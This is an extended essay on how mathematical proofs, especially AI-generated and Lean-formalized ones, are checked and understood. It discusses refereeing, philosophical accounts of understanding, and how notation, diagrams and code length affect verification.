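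Referees for the Annals of Mathematics spent years trying to check all of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Hales had announced the proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. The referees reported that they were "99% certain", an expert opinion rather than a measured error rate, and that they could not check all the computations. The main paper appeared in 2005 with a caveat to that effect. Hales had already started a project called Flyspeck to formalize the whole proof, and its members finished in 2014.

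### Proof as a social process

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that confidence in a theorem builds up long after publication. People read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it, generalize it and use it, and a result that survives all this deserves belief. The three were arguing against attempts to prove programs correct. They said such proofs can't earn the same trust, because they are long, mechanical and unreadable, so nobody will put them through this process.

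DeMillo and Lipton restated the argument in November 2026, aiming it at OpenAI's October release. They write that a proof that a machine has checked but no person can read gives us a single bit of information, verified or not verified. Even assuming that the formal statement is right and the software has no faults, they see no use in knowing that a proof exists if nobody can take ideas from it. They also argue that putting files on GitHub doesn't oblige anyone to read them. They propose that a company instead choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts, and send someone who can explain the result and answer the audience's questions.

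The history of Euler's formula is a good example of what critical readers contribute. For a solid with flat faces, the formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. Euler had a proof that others accepted. Yet V − E + F is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cubical hollow inside. Mathematicians needed about another century of counterexamples and argument to work out which solids the theorem covered. Someone who checked Euler's steps while picturing the same solids he did would probably have missed the problem.

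The social process can also miss an error for decades. In 1970 Noel Baker published a theorem about functions that are smooth on the whole complex plane and are not polynomials. According to the theorem, such a function has at most one completely invariant domain, a region that the function maps onto itself and that no point from outside enters. About fifty years later Lasse Rempe-Gillen showed that a key step in the proof was false, and that even the simple function eᶻ + z is a counterexample to that step. By then other mathematicians had relied on the theorem, included it in surveys, and adapted its proof to new problems without noticing the flaw. Schleicher reported in 2022 that Baker's theorem was an open question again, along with the main results of several later papers.

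Baker's proof had been through most of what DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis ask for, and mathematicians spread its mistake when they generalized and adapted it. Such cases may not be rare. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, another contributor to *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, cites evidence that about a third of published, refereed mathematics papers contain significant errors.

Mathematicians can also come to believe a theorem before anyone has read a proof of it. Within a day of the release of Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, others had rebuilt it and run several independent checkers on it, and the organizations behind Lean and its library had certified both the statement and the proof, but nobody had yet written the argument out for human readers. Fukui concludes that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social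 process would end up, since people now examine the formal statement before the proof and try to understand the argument after it. DeMillo and Lipton could fairly reply that mathematicians have accepted the theorem but have yet to absorb a proof, but they would then be giving up the claim that a theorem becomes believable only through its readers.

### Nine readers for one proof

For an AI proof in ordinary prose, readers are still the main check, and the social account fits much better. The most successful case so far concerns Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this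 by constructing arrangements, for arbitrarily large n, that have at least n¹⁺ᵋ such pairs for one fixed ε > 0.

The construction generalizes the grid. The points of a grid correspond to the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced this number system with an infinite sequence of larger ones that contain many more numbers of absolute value 1. Adding such a number to a point moves the point by one unit, so each such number produces many unit distances.

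In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine mathematicians, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), presented a "digested" version of the proof, which OpenAI had shown them before announcing it. El Louadi emphasizes that this version appeared on the day of the announcement, but attributes it to five mathematicians. The group confirmed the steps and also simplified the argument. The model had used a large set of prime numbers and had to keep several quantities in balance, but Will Sawin saw that a single prime was enough. The group also traced the crucial ideas to earlier work in number theory and calculated an explicit exponent, about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Thomas Bloom wrote that the original proof was completely valid and that people had significantly improved it.

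Not all of these nine checked the whole proof. OpenAI had asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the relevant number theory. Timothy Gowers wrote that he lacked the background for a detailed assessment, but that if the Annals had asked him for a quick opinion on such a paper by a human author, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He must have relied partly on his colleagues, as readers of a journal rely on its referees. *Beyond the Library* (2026), a later paper, supports their verdict. It describes a formal proof of the theorem in 14,831 lines of Lean, which assumes only two older results.

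The circumstances were unusually favorable because the problem was famous, the proof was short enough to understand, and the company had recruited suitable experts in advance. El Louadi contrasts this case with OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, whose Lean files OpenAI listed as reviewed by AI agents.

### Refereeing AI proofs in bulk

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on 39 solutions that four systems wrote to ten problems, each solution at most twelve pages long. Thirty experts refereed the solutions at a two-day meeting at Harvard in June. At least two referees reported on each solution, without knowing which system had written it.

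The possible verdicts were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, and rejection. Some referees were unsure where minor revisions ended, so the organizers told them to call a revision minor if they were so confident that a mathematician in the field could fix the gap that they wouldn't need to see the correction. This test is a practical version of the standard view, because the referee judges whether the missing steps exist without anyone having to write them down.

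Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution in the top two categories. One of these solutions, to a problem on random differential equations, used a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on one problem in metric geometry. The best system, ProofCouncil, produced passing solutions to six problems at about $350 each, while single queries to GPT-5.5 Pro, at about $12 each, solved four of the nine problems compared (*ProofCouncil*, 2026).

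Referees repeatedly complained that the AI systems explained routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions justified a key claim by appealing to "standard arguments", and some cited papers that did not contain the result. This is a serious problem for readers who check only parts of a proof. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, explains that human authors usually leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and that readers can use these to decide where to slow down. AI polish can remove these signs. A referee then has to find the difficult steps without help, and the amount of detail given to each step may be misleading.

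Referees didn't always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned their reports into a test for automatic proof checkers. It dropped the weakest system, then kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed. That is sensible for a test, but it removes the cases where a second expert's opinion matters most.

For the third batch, in October 2026, the organizers began to penalize systems for wasting readers' time. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness. Five systems took part. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and Siege solved three and declined to answer five.

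OpenAI's October release had no refereeing on this scale, and the company withdrew three of the papers a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the sign error behind the withdrawals invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two depended. These papers had no Lean code, so their withdrawal is better evidence about prose proofs than about machine verification, although DeMillo and Lipton count such withdrawals against the latter. Avigad is right that dividing mathematics into separate results can keep a mistake from spreading, but only if somebody checks the result on which the others rest.

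Thirty referees working for two days spend sixty days of expert time on 39 short papers. At the same rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days of expert time, even if none was longer than twelve pages. Volunteers were scarce even before that release. Tao wrote in August that the online database of Erdős problems held dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that no expert had yet offered to check and vouch for a substantial number of them.

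## What it is to understand a proof, and whether checking requires it

In 1908 the mathematician Henri Poincaré asked whether people understand a proof once they have examined each step and found it correct. He thought a few would say yes, but that most don't feel they have understood it until they also know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another". If people can confirm that each step is correct without knowing the reason for the order, they can check a proof without understanding it. Whether they can do so depends partly on what it means to understand a proof.

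### Understanding as rebuilding a plan

According to *Understanding in mathematics* (Hamami and Morris, 2024), a person understands a proof if and only if they have rationally reconstructed the plan behind it. This notion of a plan comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who studied how people break a large intention, such as building a house, into smaller ones, such as digging the foundations.

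In a proof, every intention is an intention to get some conclusion from some assumptions. An intention to *infer* something needs only a single deductive step. An intention to *show* something is too large to carry out directly, so the author has to break it into an ordered list of smaller intentions. A complete plan is a tree with the intention to show the theorem at its root and an intention to infer at the end of every branch. The written proof reports the inferences in the order a reader should make them.

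Hamami and Morris illustrate this with a proof that some relation is an equivalence relation. This means that everything is related to itself (the relation is reflexive), that b is related to a whenever a is related to b (symmetric), and that a is related to c whenever a is related to b and b to c (transitive). They leave the relation unspecified. Suppose it holds between two whole numbers a and b when a − b is a multiple of 5. The plan is then:

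- Show that the relation is an equivalence relation.
  1. Show that it is reflexive.
     - Infer this from a − a = 0, which is a multiple of 5.
  2. Show that it is symmetric.
     - Infer this from b − a = −(a − b).
  3. Show that it is transitive.
     - Infer that a − c = (a − b) + (b − c).
     - Infer that this is a multiple of 5, because it is the sum of two multiples of 5.
  4. Infer from 1, 2 and 3 that it is an equivalence relation.

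Item 4 is the last line of the written proof, but the author chose it at the start, along with items 1 to 3. Someone who only verifies the proof checks the inferences in the order they are written and doesn't need the tree.

To reconstruct the plan, the reader first has to recover the tree from the page and then, for each branching, reproduce the reasoning that leads from the larger intention to the smaller ones. The second step is easy here because the definition of an equivalence relation supplies the first branching. A reader may succeed with some branches and fail with others, so understanding comes in degrees, and one can say exactly where it is missing.

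The two parts come apart in James McKay's 1959 proof of a theorem of Cauchy's about groups. A group is a collection of elements with an associative multiplication, an identity element 1, and an inverse for every element. The theorem concerns a finite group with n elements and a prime p that divides n. It states that the number r of solutions to xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p. McKay argued roughly as follows:

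1. Consider all lists of p elements whose product is 1. There are nᵖ⁻¹ of them, because we can choose the first p − 1 entries freely and the last must then be the inverse of their product.
2. Moving the first entry of such a list to the end gives another such list.
3. If all the entries are equal, this changes nothing. Otherwise, repeating the move produces p different lists, because p is prime. (With four entries, the list a, b, a, b would give only two.)
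4. The lists with equal entries correspond to the r solutions, and the others fall into some number s of sets with p lists each. So nᵖ⁻¹ = r + sp.
5. Since p divides both nᵖ⁻¹ and sp, it divides r.

A student can confirm every line of this and still wonder why anyone would think of the lists. McKay's introduction explains this with the case p = 2. Each row of the group's multiplication table contains 1 exactly once. Off the diagonal, the 1s come in pairs, because ba = 1 whenever ab = 1. If the number of rows is even, the number of 1s on the diagonal must also be even. Those 1s mark the solutions of x² = 1. The lists generalize the positions in the table, and rotating them generalizes the pairing.

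Hamami and Morris say that even if nobody planned an AI-written proof, people can read it as if a rational planner had produced it and build a plan that fits. Mathematicians have done something similar with proofs by Euler and Gauss, finding better reasons for some steps than Euler and Gauss could have had. This extends the account to machine-written proofs, although the reader is then only loosely "reconstructing" a plan. A harder case is a step that an AI system found by enormous search, where the only evident reason for the step is that it worked. On this account, nobody fully understands a proof with such a step until somebody finds another reason for it.

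### Understanding as ability

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, identifies understanding with a set of abilities. A teacher asked what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply. Similarly, understanding a proof includes being able to justify each inference and to discover the proof "and others like it".

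One of Avigad's examples starts from an observation by Diophantus. Both 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 7² + 4². This always happens, and school algebra proves it:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

A reader can check the formula by multiplying out both sides and still not see where it comes from. A second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. The norm of such a number is (a + bi)(a − bi), which equals a² + b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms. If x and y are sums of two squares, they are the norms of two such numbers, so xy is the norm of the product of those numbers and is also a sum of two squares. A reader who has learned this method can replace i with √−2 and prove the same fact about numbers of the form a² + 2b².

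Hamami and Morris consider their account compatible with Avigad's, since they describe how a person comes to understand a proof and he describes the state the person ends up in. They went through eleven abilities that Avigad had listed in 2008. They traced five, such as giving an overview of the proof and explaining why a step is natural, to the plan. They attributed two, including defending the proof against a skeptic, to verification, and the other four, such as giving examples and drawing diagrams, to general mathematical skill.

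The accounts still differ about some readers. A student might be able to use norms to prove the fact about a² + 2b² but be unable to say how anyone thought of bringing i into a question about whole numbers. On the plan account, this student has missed the most important branching. On the ability account, the student has a good deal of what matters, having found another proof like the first. Avigad now also asks for the ability to discover the original proof, which narrows the gap between the accounts. Another reader might instead be able to give the reason for every branching but be unable to recast the argument or work out an example. Hamami and Morris would credit this reader with full understanding of the proof, and Avigad presumably would not.

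Avigad intends the ability account to apply to neural networks and research communities as well as individual people. If an AI system can adapt its own unreadable proof to new problems, on this account it understands the proof at least partly, even if no person does. The plan account better explains what a confused reader is missing, as it does with McKay's proof. But mathematicians who want to learn from a machine-written proof mostly want to gain abilities.

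### Does checking require reconstruction?

McKay's proof shows that people can verify a short proof without knowing its plan. A long one may be different, and there is a simple argument that nobody can check it without in effect producing it again:

1. To verify a proof is to be justified in believing that every step follows.
2. Long proofs omit steps.
3. A reader is justified in believing that an omitted step follows only if the reader supplies it.
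4. To supply the omitted steps is to re-derive the proof.
5. So to verify a long proof, a reader must re-derive it.

People often believe a proof on less than the first premise requires. The topologist William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), observed that experts came to think Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was basically correct because of its high-level ideas, long before they could check the details. They were right about the approach, but the proof had a gap. This suggests that the first premise is correct about what "verify" means, and that people can have good reason to expect a theorem to hold without having verified its proof. The premise doesn't require one person to do all the work, however. Several specialists can meet the standard together by each checking a part.

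The second premise is true only of written proofs. A formal proof contains every step, so the kernel doesn't have to supply any. Omitting a step can hide a gap in the argument, as it did in Fukui's magic-square manuscript. He had argued that certain expressions are not squares as polynomials, but he needed the stronger claim that they never take square values. The first claim doesn't imply the second, since t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square.

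The third premise is false as it stands. A reader may accept an omitted step because it is a known theorem, or because somebody can produce the argument on request. As a graduate student, Thurston was very suspicious of results that everyone cited and nobody proved. When he asked, people could explain them or direct him to someone who could. The confidence he gained was justified, but it depended on having people to ask. The premise is closer to true for a new proof written by an AI system. A reader can ask the system to expand a step, but the answer is more text to check, and the person who released the proof may not be able to help. Alpöge, for example, said that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around his proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

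The fourth premise wrongly equates filling a gap in a proof with finding the proof. A reader of McKay's argument has to see why there are nᵖ⁻¹ lists, but doesn't have to come up with the idea of using them. A missing step is much easier to supply when the reader knows where it starts and where it should end. Experts sometimes choose to re-derive whole passages. Thurston wrote that in a familiar field he concentrated on the thoughts between the lines, and often felt that he could write out the details more easily than work out what was on the page. An expert who reads this way may produce a correct argument without noticing that the written one is wrong.

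So the conclusion doesn't follow. Somebody has to supply each omitted step that readers have no other good reason to accept, but those steps may be far less than the whole proof, and none of the premises is about the plan. Still, a plan helps human readers a great deal. Thurston thought people were not very good at checking formal correctness but quite good at spotting weaknesses in an argument. Avigad likewise says that we become confident in written proofs by understanding them rather than by checking them formally. Understanding is therefore one of the best ways for people to check a proof, but a kernel can check one without understanding it.

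### What each kind of reading can catch

These ways of reading a proof catch different mistakes.

| What the reader does | Mistakes this can catch | Mistakes this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-derives every step | False steps, gaps, missing assumptions | Slips on the page that the reader corrects without noticing |
| Follows the steps as written | Wrong signs, bad algebra, inferences that don't follow | Gaps that the reader takes on trust |
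| Rebuilds the plan | Approaches that cannot work, circular arguments, hypotheses that the proof never uses | Local errors inside a sensible plan |
| Checks only the result | False conclusions, if a test exposes them | Bad proofs of true theorems |

A reader who follows the calculation can find a mistake like the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three papers, but someone interested only in the plan of the proof could easily miss it. The gap in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was also in the details.

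A reader who knows the plan of a proof can sometimes reject it without going through it. Cauchy's theorem implies that if a prime p divides the number of elements in a finite group, the group has an element whose pth power is the first to equal 1. If a proof of this never used the fact that p is prime, it would also apply to 4, and would show that every group of four elements has an element whose fourth power is the first to equal 1. But the symmetries of a rectangle that isn't a square form a group of four elements, and doing any of them twice brings the rectangle back to where it started. The proof must therefore contain a mistake somewhere.

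Some mathematicians accepted a faulty argument about the integral of 1/x. Its conclusion is true, so checking the result wouldn't expose the flaw. The flaw hardly matters to someone who only wants to use the formula. Some results also come with a certificate that makes them easy to check without the derivation.

### Understanding as a goal

Thurston argued that understanding is what mathematicians are trying to produce. If he is right, a reliable kernel doesn't make understanding unnecessary, because people want it for more than checking. In his view, the controversy over the four-color theorem came from a continuing desire to understand it and had little to do with doubts about its truth. He compared the controversy to what happens when people new to computers print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list.

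Thurston's best evidence came from early in his career, when he rapidly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. He published the most important ones in a style that outsiders found forbidding. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field, and graduate students stopped entering it, though many interesting questions remained. Thurston had assumed that people wanted answers, but he concluded that they wanted personal understanding more, and also theorems of their own to take credit for. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he wrote notes that tried to convey how he actually thought, and sent them to about 1,200 people.

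Thurston's explanation of why people left foliations is one man's account, and it gives two causes that are hard to separate. He also had a reputation to defend. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was answering the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn, who had used his work as an example of insight without a fully published proof. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience to what others need. That is a reasonable answer to Thurston's praise of informal communication, but it does less to explain why people left foliations even though he had published his main proofs there.

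In 1999, Yehuda Rav tested the same idea by imagining an infallible machine that answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical statement. Rav thought the machine would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians develop their concepts and methods by trying to prove things. Attempts to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, had produced methods that Rav valued more than the answer.

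An AI system that writes formal proofs is more useful than Rav's oracle, because people can study what it writes. Alpöge released more than 17 million lines of Lean for the Riemann hypothesis. Five days later, Fukui reports, a rewritten version proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines. By then someone had written a 265-page guide to the argument, though it assumed thirteen needed facts without proof, and three mathematicians had proposed a public collaboration to produce a readable proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of a prose version at 60,000 pages; Alpöge had mentioned 250,000, but later said that was a joke. So far, though, mathematicians are not much better off than if they had asked the oracle. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why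 the theorem is true."

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argued in December 2026 that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable, meaning that mathematicians can grasp it and pass its ideas on to each other. They connect this with justification, arguing that a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle a person can check it alone.

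That describes well what a reader gets from following a written proof, but it doesn't clearly rule out a formal one. A person can also run a kernel alone, and Duede had argued earlier, with Davey, that people who understand a checker can know a theorem whose proof they haven't read. The two positions are compatible if someone can know that a theorem is true without having a proof in De Toffoli and Duede's sense, in which case part of the dispute is about the word "proof". Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, take a stronger position, that being formalizable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge.

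### From solution to textbook

Tao avoids the question of definition by asking what mathematicians want when they set out to solve a problem. He starts with the simplest goal, solving as many problems as possible, and adds to it each time he sees how someone could meet the goal and still leave mathematicians dissatisfied. He ends with five stages:

1. Someone solves the problem.
2. Someone verifies the solution. Otherwise, the easiest way to score well is to produce wrong proofs of famous conjectures.
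3. Someone explains it clearly, so that other mathematicians can understand it.
4. The mathematical community digests and accepts it, and people begin to use it in their own work.
5. The result becomes part of the standard theory, in its natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Tao considers the last stage the slowest and the most valuable, and points out that AI systems learned their mathematics from the textbooks and papers it produced. AI has sped up the first two stages far more than the others, so he expects a backlog at the later stages, which he calls "proof indigestion". He would give more credit for explaining and refereeing and less for being first. He also proposes that mathematicians shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that they should treat a proof no human can explain as incomplete, even if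 a machine has verified it. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson made a similar argument in *The concept of proof within the context of machine mathematics* (2023), when proof assistants still needed help with steps that mathematicians found obvious. He wrote that if automation ever found truly deep proofs, people would have to insist on intelligible justifications.

Fukui argues instead that once people have fixed the formal statement, the kernel settles whether the proof establishes it. He says people are left with an "understanding debt", because they can't apply a method to the next problem without understanding it, but the theorem's truth doesn't depend on their understanding. The day after Alpöge's release, the commentator Alberto Romero wrote in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that it seemed safe to say we know the Riemann hypothesis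 is true, even without the "hows" or "whys".

Some defenders of understanding agree. In *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, Srivastava (2026) imagines a machine producing a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover the ideas that made Wiles's proof important. Those ideas concern modularity, a connection between two apparently unrelated kinds of mathematical object.

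The reply is right about truth, and knowing that something is true can be useful even without an explanation. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast procedure for deciding whether a number is prime, but his guarantee depended on a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof covers that form, so the guarantee no longer depends on an unproved assumption, though nobody can yet explain why the hypothesis holds. Tao's rule, applied strictly, would have kept the proof out of the journals until someone could explain it. People who use Miller's procedure have no reason to wait for the explanation, but number theorists who hope to prove similar hypotheses about other functions still need it.

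## How notation and layout change what a reader can check

Representation here means the form in which a reader sees a piece of reasoning: its notation, diagrams, definitions, division into lemmas, and whether it is in prose or formal code. Two texts with the same logical content can differ greatly in what a person can verify by reading them.

A short proof shows that a group has only one identity element. If e and f are both identities, then e = ef = f. The first equality holds because f is an identity, and the second because e is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Mathematical Practice*, a version using only the axioms of group theory and the rules of formal logic takes about 30 lines, and its symbol for multiplication looks something like f₂². Most people would find the short proof much easier to check, even though the long one has no gaps.

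### Two proofs about 65

Avigad's two proofs that a product of two sums of two squares is another such sum look quite different with numbers in them. Since 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², expanding the brackets gives

5 × 13 = (2² + 1²)(3² + 2²) = 36 + 16 + 9 + 4.

That is a sum of four squares. To get two, subtract and add 24, which is twice 2 × 1 × 3 × 2:

(36 − 24 + 4) + (16 + 24 + 9) = 16 + 49 = 4² + 7².

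The other proof multiplies two complex numbers, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 6 + 4i + 3i + 2i² = 4 + 7i. The norm of a + bi is a² + b², so the factors have norms 5 and 13. Norms multiply, so the norm of the product, 4² + 7², must be 65.

A wrong sign is easy to find in the first proof. If its general formula had ac + bd instead of ac − bd, these numbers would give 8² + 7² = 113. A reader who expands the brackets can also see the cause, because two terms that should cancel add up to 48. The norm proof has fewer signs to get wrong, but its notation is easier to corrupt. The norm of α is α times ᾱ, and copying text from a PDF can drop the bar.

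Norms make it easier to notice a missing case. Someone might claim that 4² + 7² is the only way to write 65 as a sum of two squares. A reader who knows that 3 − 2i has the same norm as 3 + 2i can replace 3 + 2i with 3 − 2i and get (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, so 65 is also 8² + 1². In the first proof, the reader would have to change two signs for no obvious reason to get the same result.

A false assumption is harder to spot in the norm proof. For example, an author might wrongly claim that a product of two sums of *three* squares is always a sum of three squares, because such sums are norms in some larger number system and norms multiply. This argument sounds as convincing as the correct proof. But 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0², while their product, 15, is not a sum of three squares, so no such number system exists. An author who had to write out a formula would have found that none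 works.

### What a reader may take from Euclid's figures

Euclid's proofs rely on diagrams, though no drawing is perfectly accurate. In *The Euclidean Diagram*, the philosopher Kenneth Manders explained how this can work by distinguishing two kinds of feature. Exact features, such as the equality of two lengths or angles, disappear if the drawing changes slightly. Co-exact features, such as one region lying inside another or two lines crossing, survive small changes. Manders found that Euclid takes only co-exact features from the figure and justifies exact ones in the text.

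Proposition I.16 of the *Elements*, for example, states that if we extend side BC of a triangle ABC to D, the exterior angle ACD is greater than each of the interior angles at A and B.

```text
    A               F
   /  \          / /
   /    \    /     /
  /       E       /
 /     /    \    /
 / /          \  /
B---------------C-------D
```

For the angle at A, the proof goes as follows:

1. Let E be the midpoint of AC. Extend BE to F so that EF = BE, and join F to C.
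2. In triangles ABE and CFE, AE = CE and BE = FE, and the angles between these sides are equal because they are opposite each other where two lines cross. The triangles are therefore congruent, so angle BAE equals angle ECF.
3. Angle ECD is greater than angle ECF.
4. Angle ECD is the exterior angle ACD, so the exterior angle is greater than the angle at A.

Step 2 uses exact facts, and Euclid justifies each of them in words. Step 3 depends on F being inside angle ACD, which Euclid never states. Readers take it from the figure, and it would still be true if F were drawn slightly out of place. But they can't skip the proof just because angle ACD looks bigger than the angle at A, since Euclid lets them compare two angles by eye only when one contains the other.

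Co-exact features aren't always safe to read off a diagram either. In *A formal system for Euclid's Elements*, Avigad, Dean and Mumma (2008) describe a line through points a and b, with c and d on opposite sides of it. The line through c and d crosses the first line at e. A reader can infer that e lies between c and d, because this is true in any such drawing. In a typical drawing e also lies between a and b, but a reader can't infer that, because e could be anywhere on the first line. The drawing doesn't show which of these features is guaranteed, so the reader has to know how it was constructed. In I.16 the construction guarantees that F is inside the angle, because F is on the same side of BC as A and on the same side of AC as D.

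Avigad and colleagues turned such rules into a formal system and proved that it is sound and complete for ruler-and-compass constructions. This helps explain how people in different cultures could read Euclid for two thousand years with little disagreement about which steps were valid. But the rules are easy to get wrong. Miller showed in *On the Inconsistency of Mumma's Eu* that an earlier diagram system by Mumma, one of Avigad's colleagues, was inconsistent, largely because of how it limited the cases a reader must consider.

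A figure can also hide an assumption about the space it sits in. On a globe, a triangle with A at the North Pole and B and C on the equator, a quarter of the way around from each other, has three right angles. The exterior angle at C is also a right angle, so the theorem fails. Euclid's construction puts F on the equator instead of inside the angle. Clark University's *Proposition 16* locates the failure in the same step for elliptic geometry, which is closely related to geometry on a sphere. *On diagrams accompanying reductio ad absurdum proofs in Euclid's Elements book I* (2022) uses similar examples to question Manders's distinction, because changing the space can change both kinds of feature without altering the drawing.

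People can read a figure reliably if they know which features carry information and which assumptions it depends on. They can also test an inference by drawing another figure that fits the same description. In *Counterexample Search in Diagram‐Based Geometric Reasoning* (2021), adults without mathematical training who correctly rejected an inference almost always produced a counterexample.

### Polished prose

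Readers of proofs also follow unstated rules. Tao calls the signs of struggle that human authors leave in a proof "natural" friction and contrasts them with "artificial" friction, such as typos and poor organization. He worries that AI polish removes both and leaves a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from". As an example, he reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in frustrated notes that Tao wrote when he was young. Tao learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and he later sought them out.

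This is one exceptional reader's memory of learning from an exceptional author, and it doesn't show that rough prose helps people find mistakes. First Proof's referees complained that routine steps were padded and hard ones rushed, which is better evidence. Readers of such a text can't judge a step's difficulty by its length, just as they can't rely on angles measured on Euclid's figure.

### Are formal proofs easier to read than prose?

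People who work on Lean sometimes argue that formal mathematics is easier to read than prose. A reader can click on a term to see its definition, and a panel in the editor shows which facts are available at any line and what remains to be proved. Readers of a prose proof have to keep track of this themselves.

*Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026) describes the opposite experience, turning Lean proofs by an AI system called AxiomProver into a paper that people could follow. The Lean code spelled out all the routine bookkeeping and used whichever lemmas were most convenient in the library. The authors had to reconstruct the ideas before they could explain them.

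The two sides are mostly talking about different tasks. Lean makes it easier to examine a single step, but a long file of equally detailed steps makes it harder to see the plan. The choice of definitions can obscure the plan further. In Maryna Viazovska's proof about packing equal balls in eight dimensions, certain integrals have the same value along many paths, so a written proof needn't specify one. A Lean proof must. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) uses paths with square corners because Lean's library had the necessary theorem only for rectangles. Someone comparing the two versions has to realize that the corners have no mathematical significance.

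A good choice of definitions can also make checking easier. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) chose data types that allowed the most direct proofs. Tan wrote the Lean code without AI and, while doing so, found many errors and omissions in the written proof.

Beginners seem to get little from Lean code. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check the steps of students' written proofs. After a five-minute introduction to the syntax, 23 students each read the code for one of their own steps. Twenty said the code gave them no further information they needed. The other three found the comments useful, which are written in ordinary prose inside the code. One student learned from the comments that Lean had accepted a step only because the equation reduced to 0 = 0, not for the reason the student had in mind. These results don't show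 what experienced Lean users can read, but they suggest that short comments can expose a problem the checker would not report.

### Shorter is not always clearer

In March 2026 the company Math, Inc. announced that its AI system Gauss had formalized the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions, which Viazovska had proved with four collaborators. Hales reports that the project generated about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) counts the eight-dimensional proof in the 200,000 lines. This is consistent with what a member of the company told Scientific American, that the 24-dimensional part alone has around 120,000. At ten seconds a line, the pruning would save one reader more than a hundred working days and leave about seventy.

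Hariharan and colleagues describe cleaning up the eight-dimensional project, which Gauss expanded from about 20,000 lines to 80,000 in five days and a later pass reduced to 60,000. Cleaning the code was harder than generating it. Gauss had repeated the same patterns in many places, proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2, and written some proofs that ran to hundreds of lines. Loeffler (2026), in *Formalizing modular forms*, gives different line counts and calls the slimmed-down code "not brilliant (but not terrible either)". Hariharan and colleagues knew that Lean had accepted the theorem, but there was so much code that they were still working out how closely the proof followed the argument they had planned.

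Removing duplicates helps readers, but other ways of shortening a proof can make it harder to follow. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes the winning entry in one track of a competition to rewrite 60 Lean proofs. The score depended on the length of the proofs and the computation needed to check them, and nobody tested whether people could read the results. *Lean Refactor* (2026) also measures success by how much shorter the proofs become.

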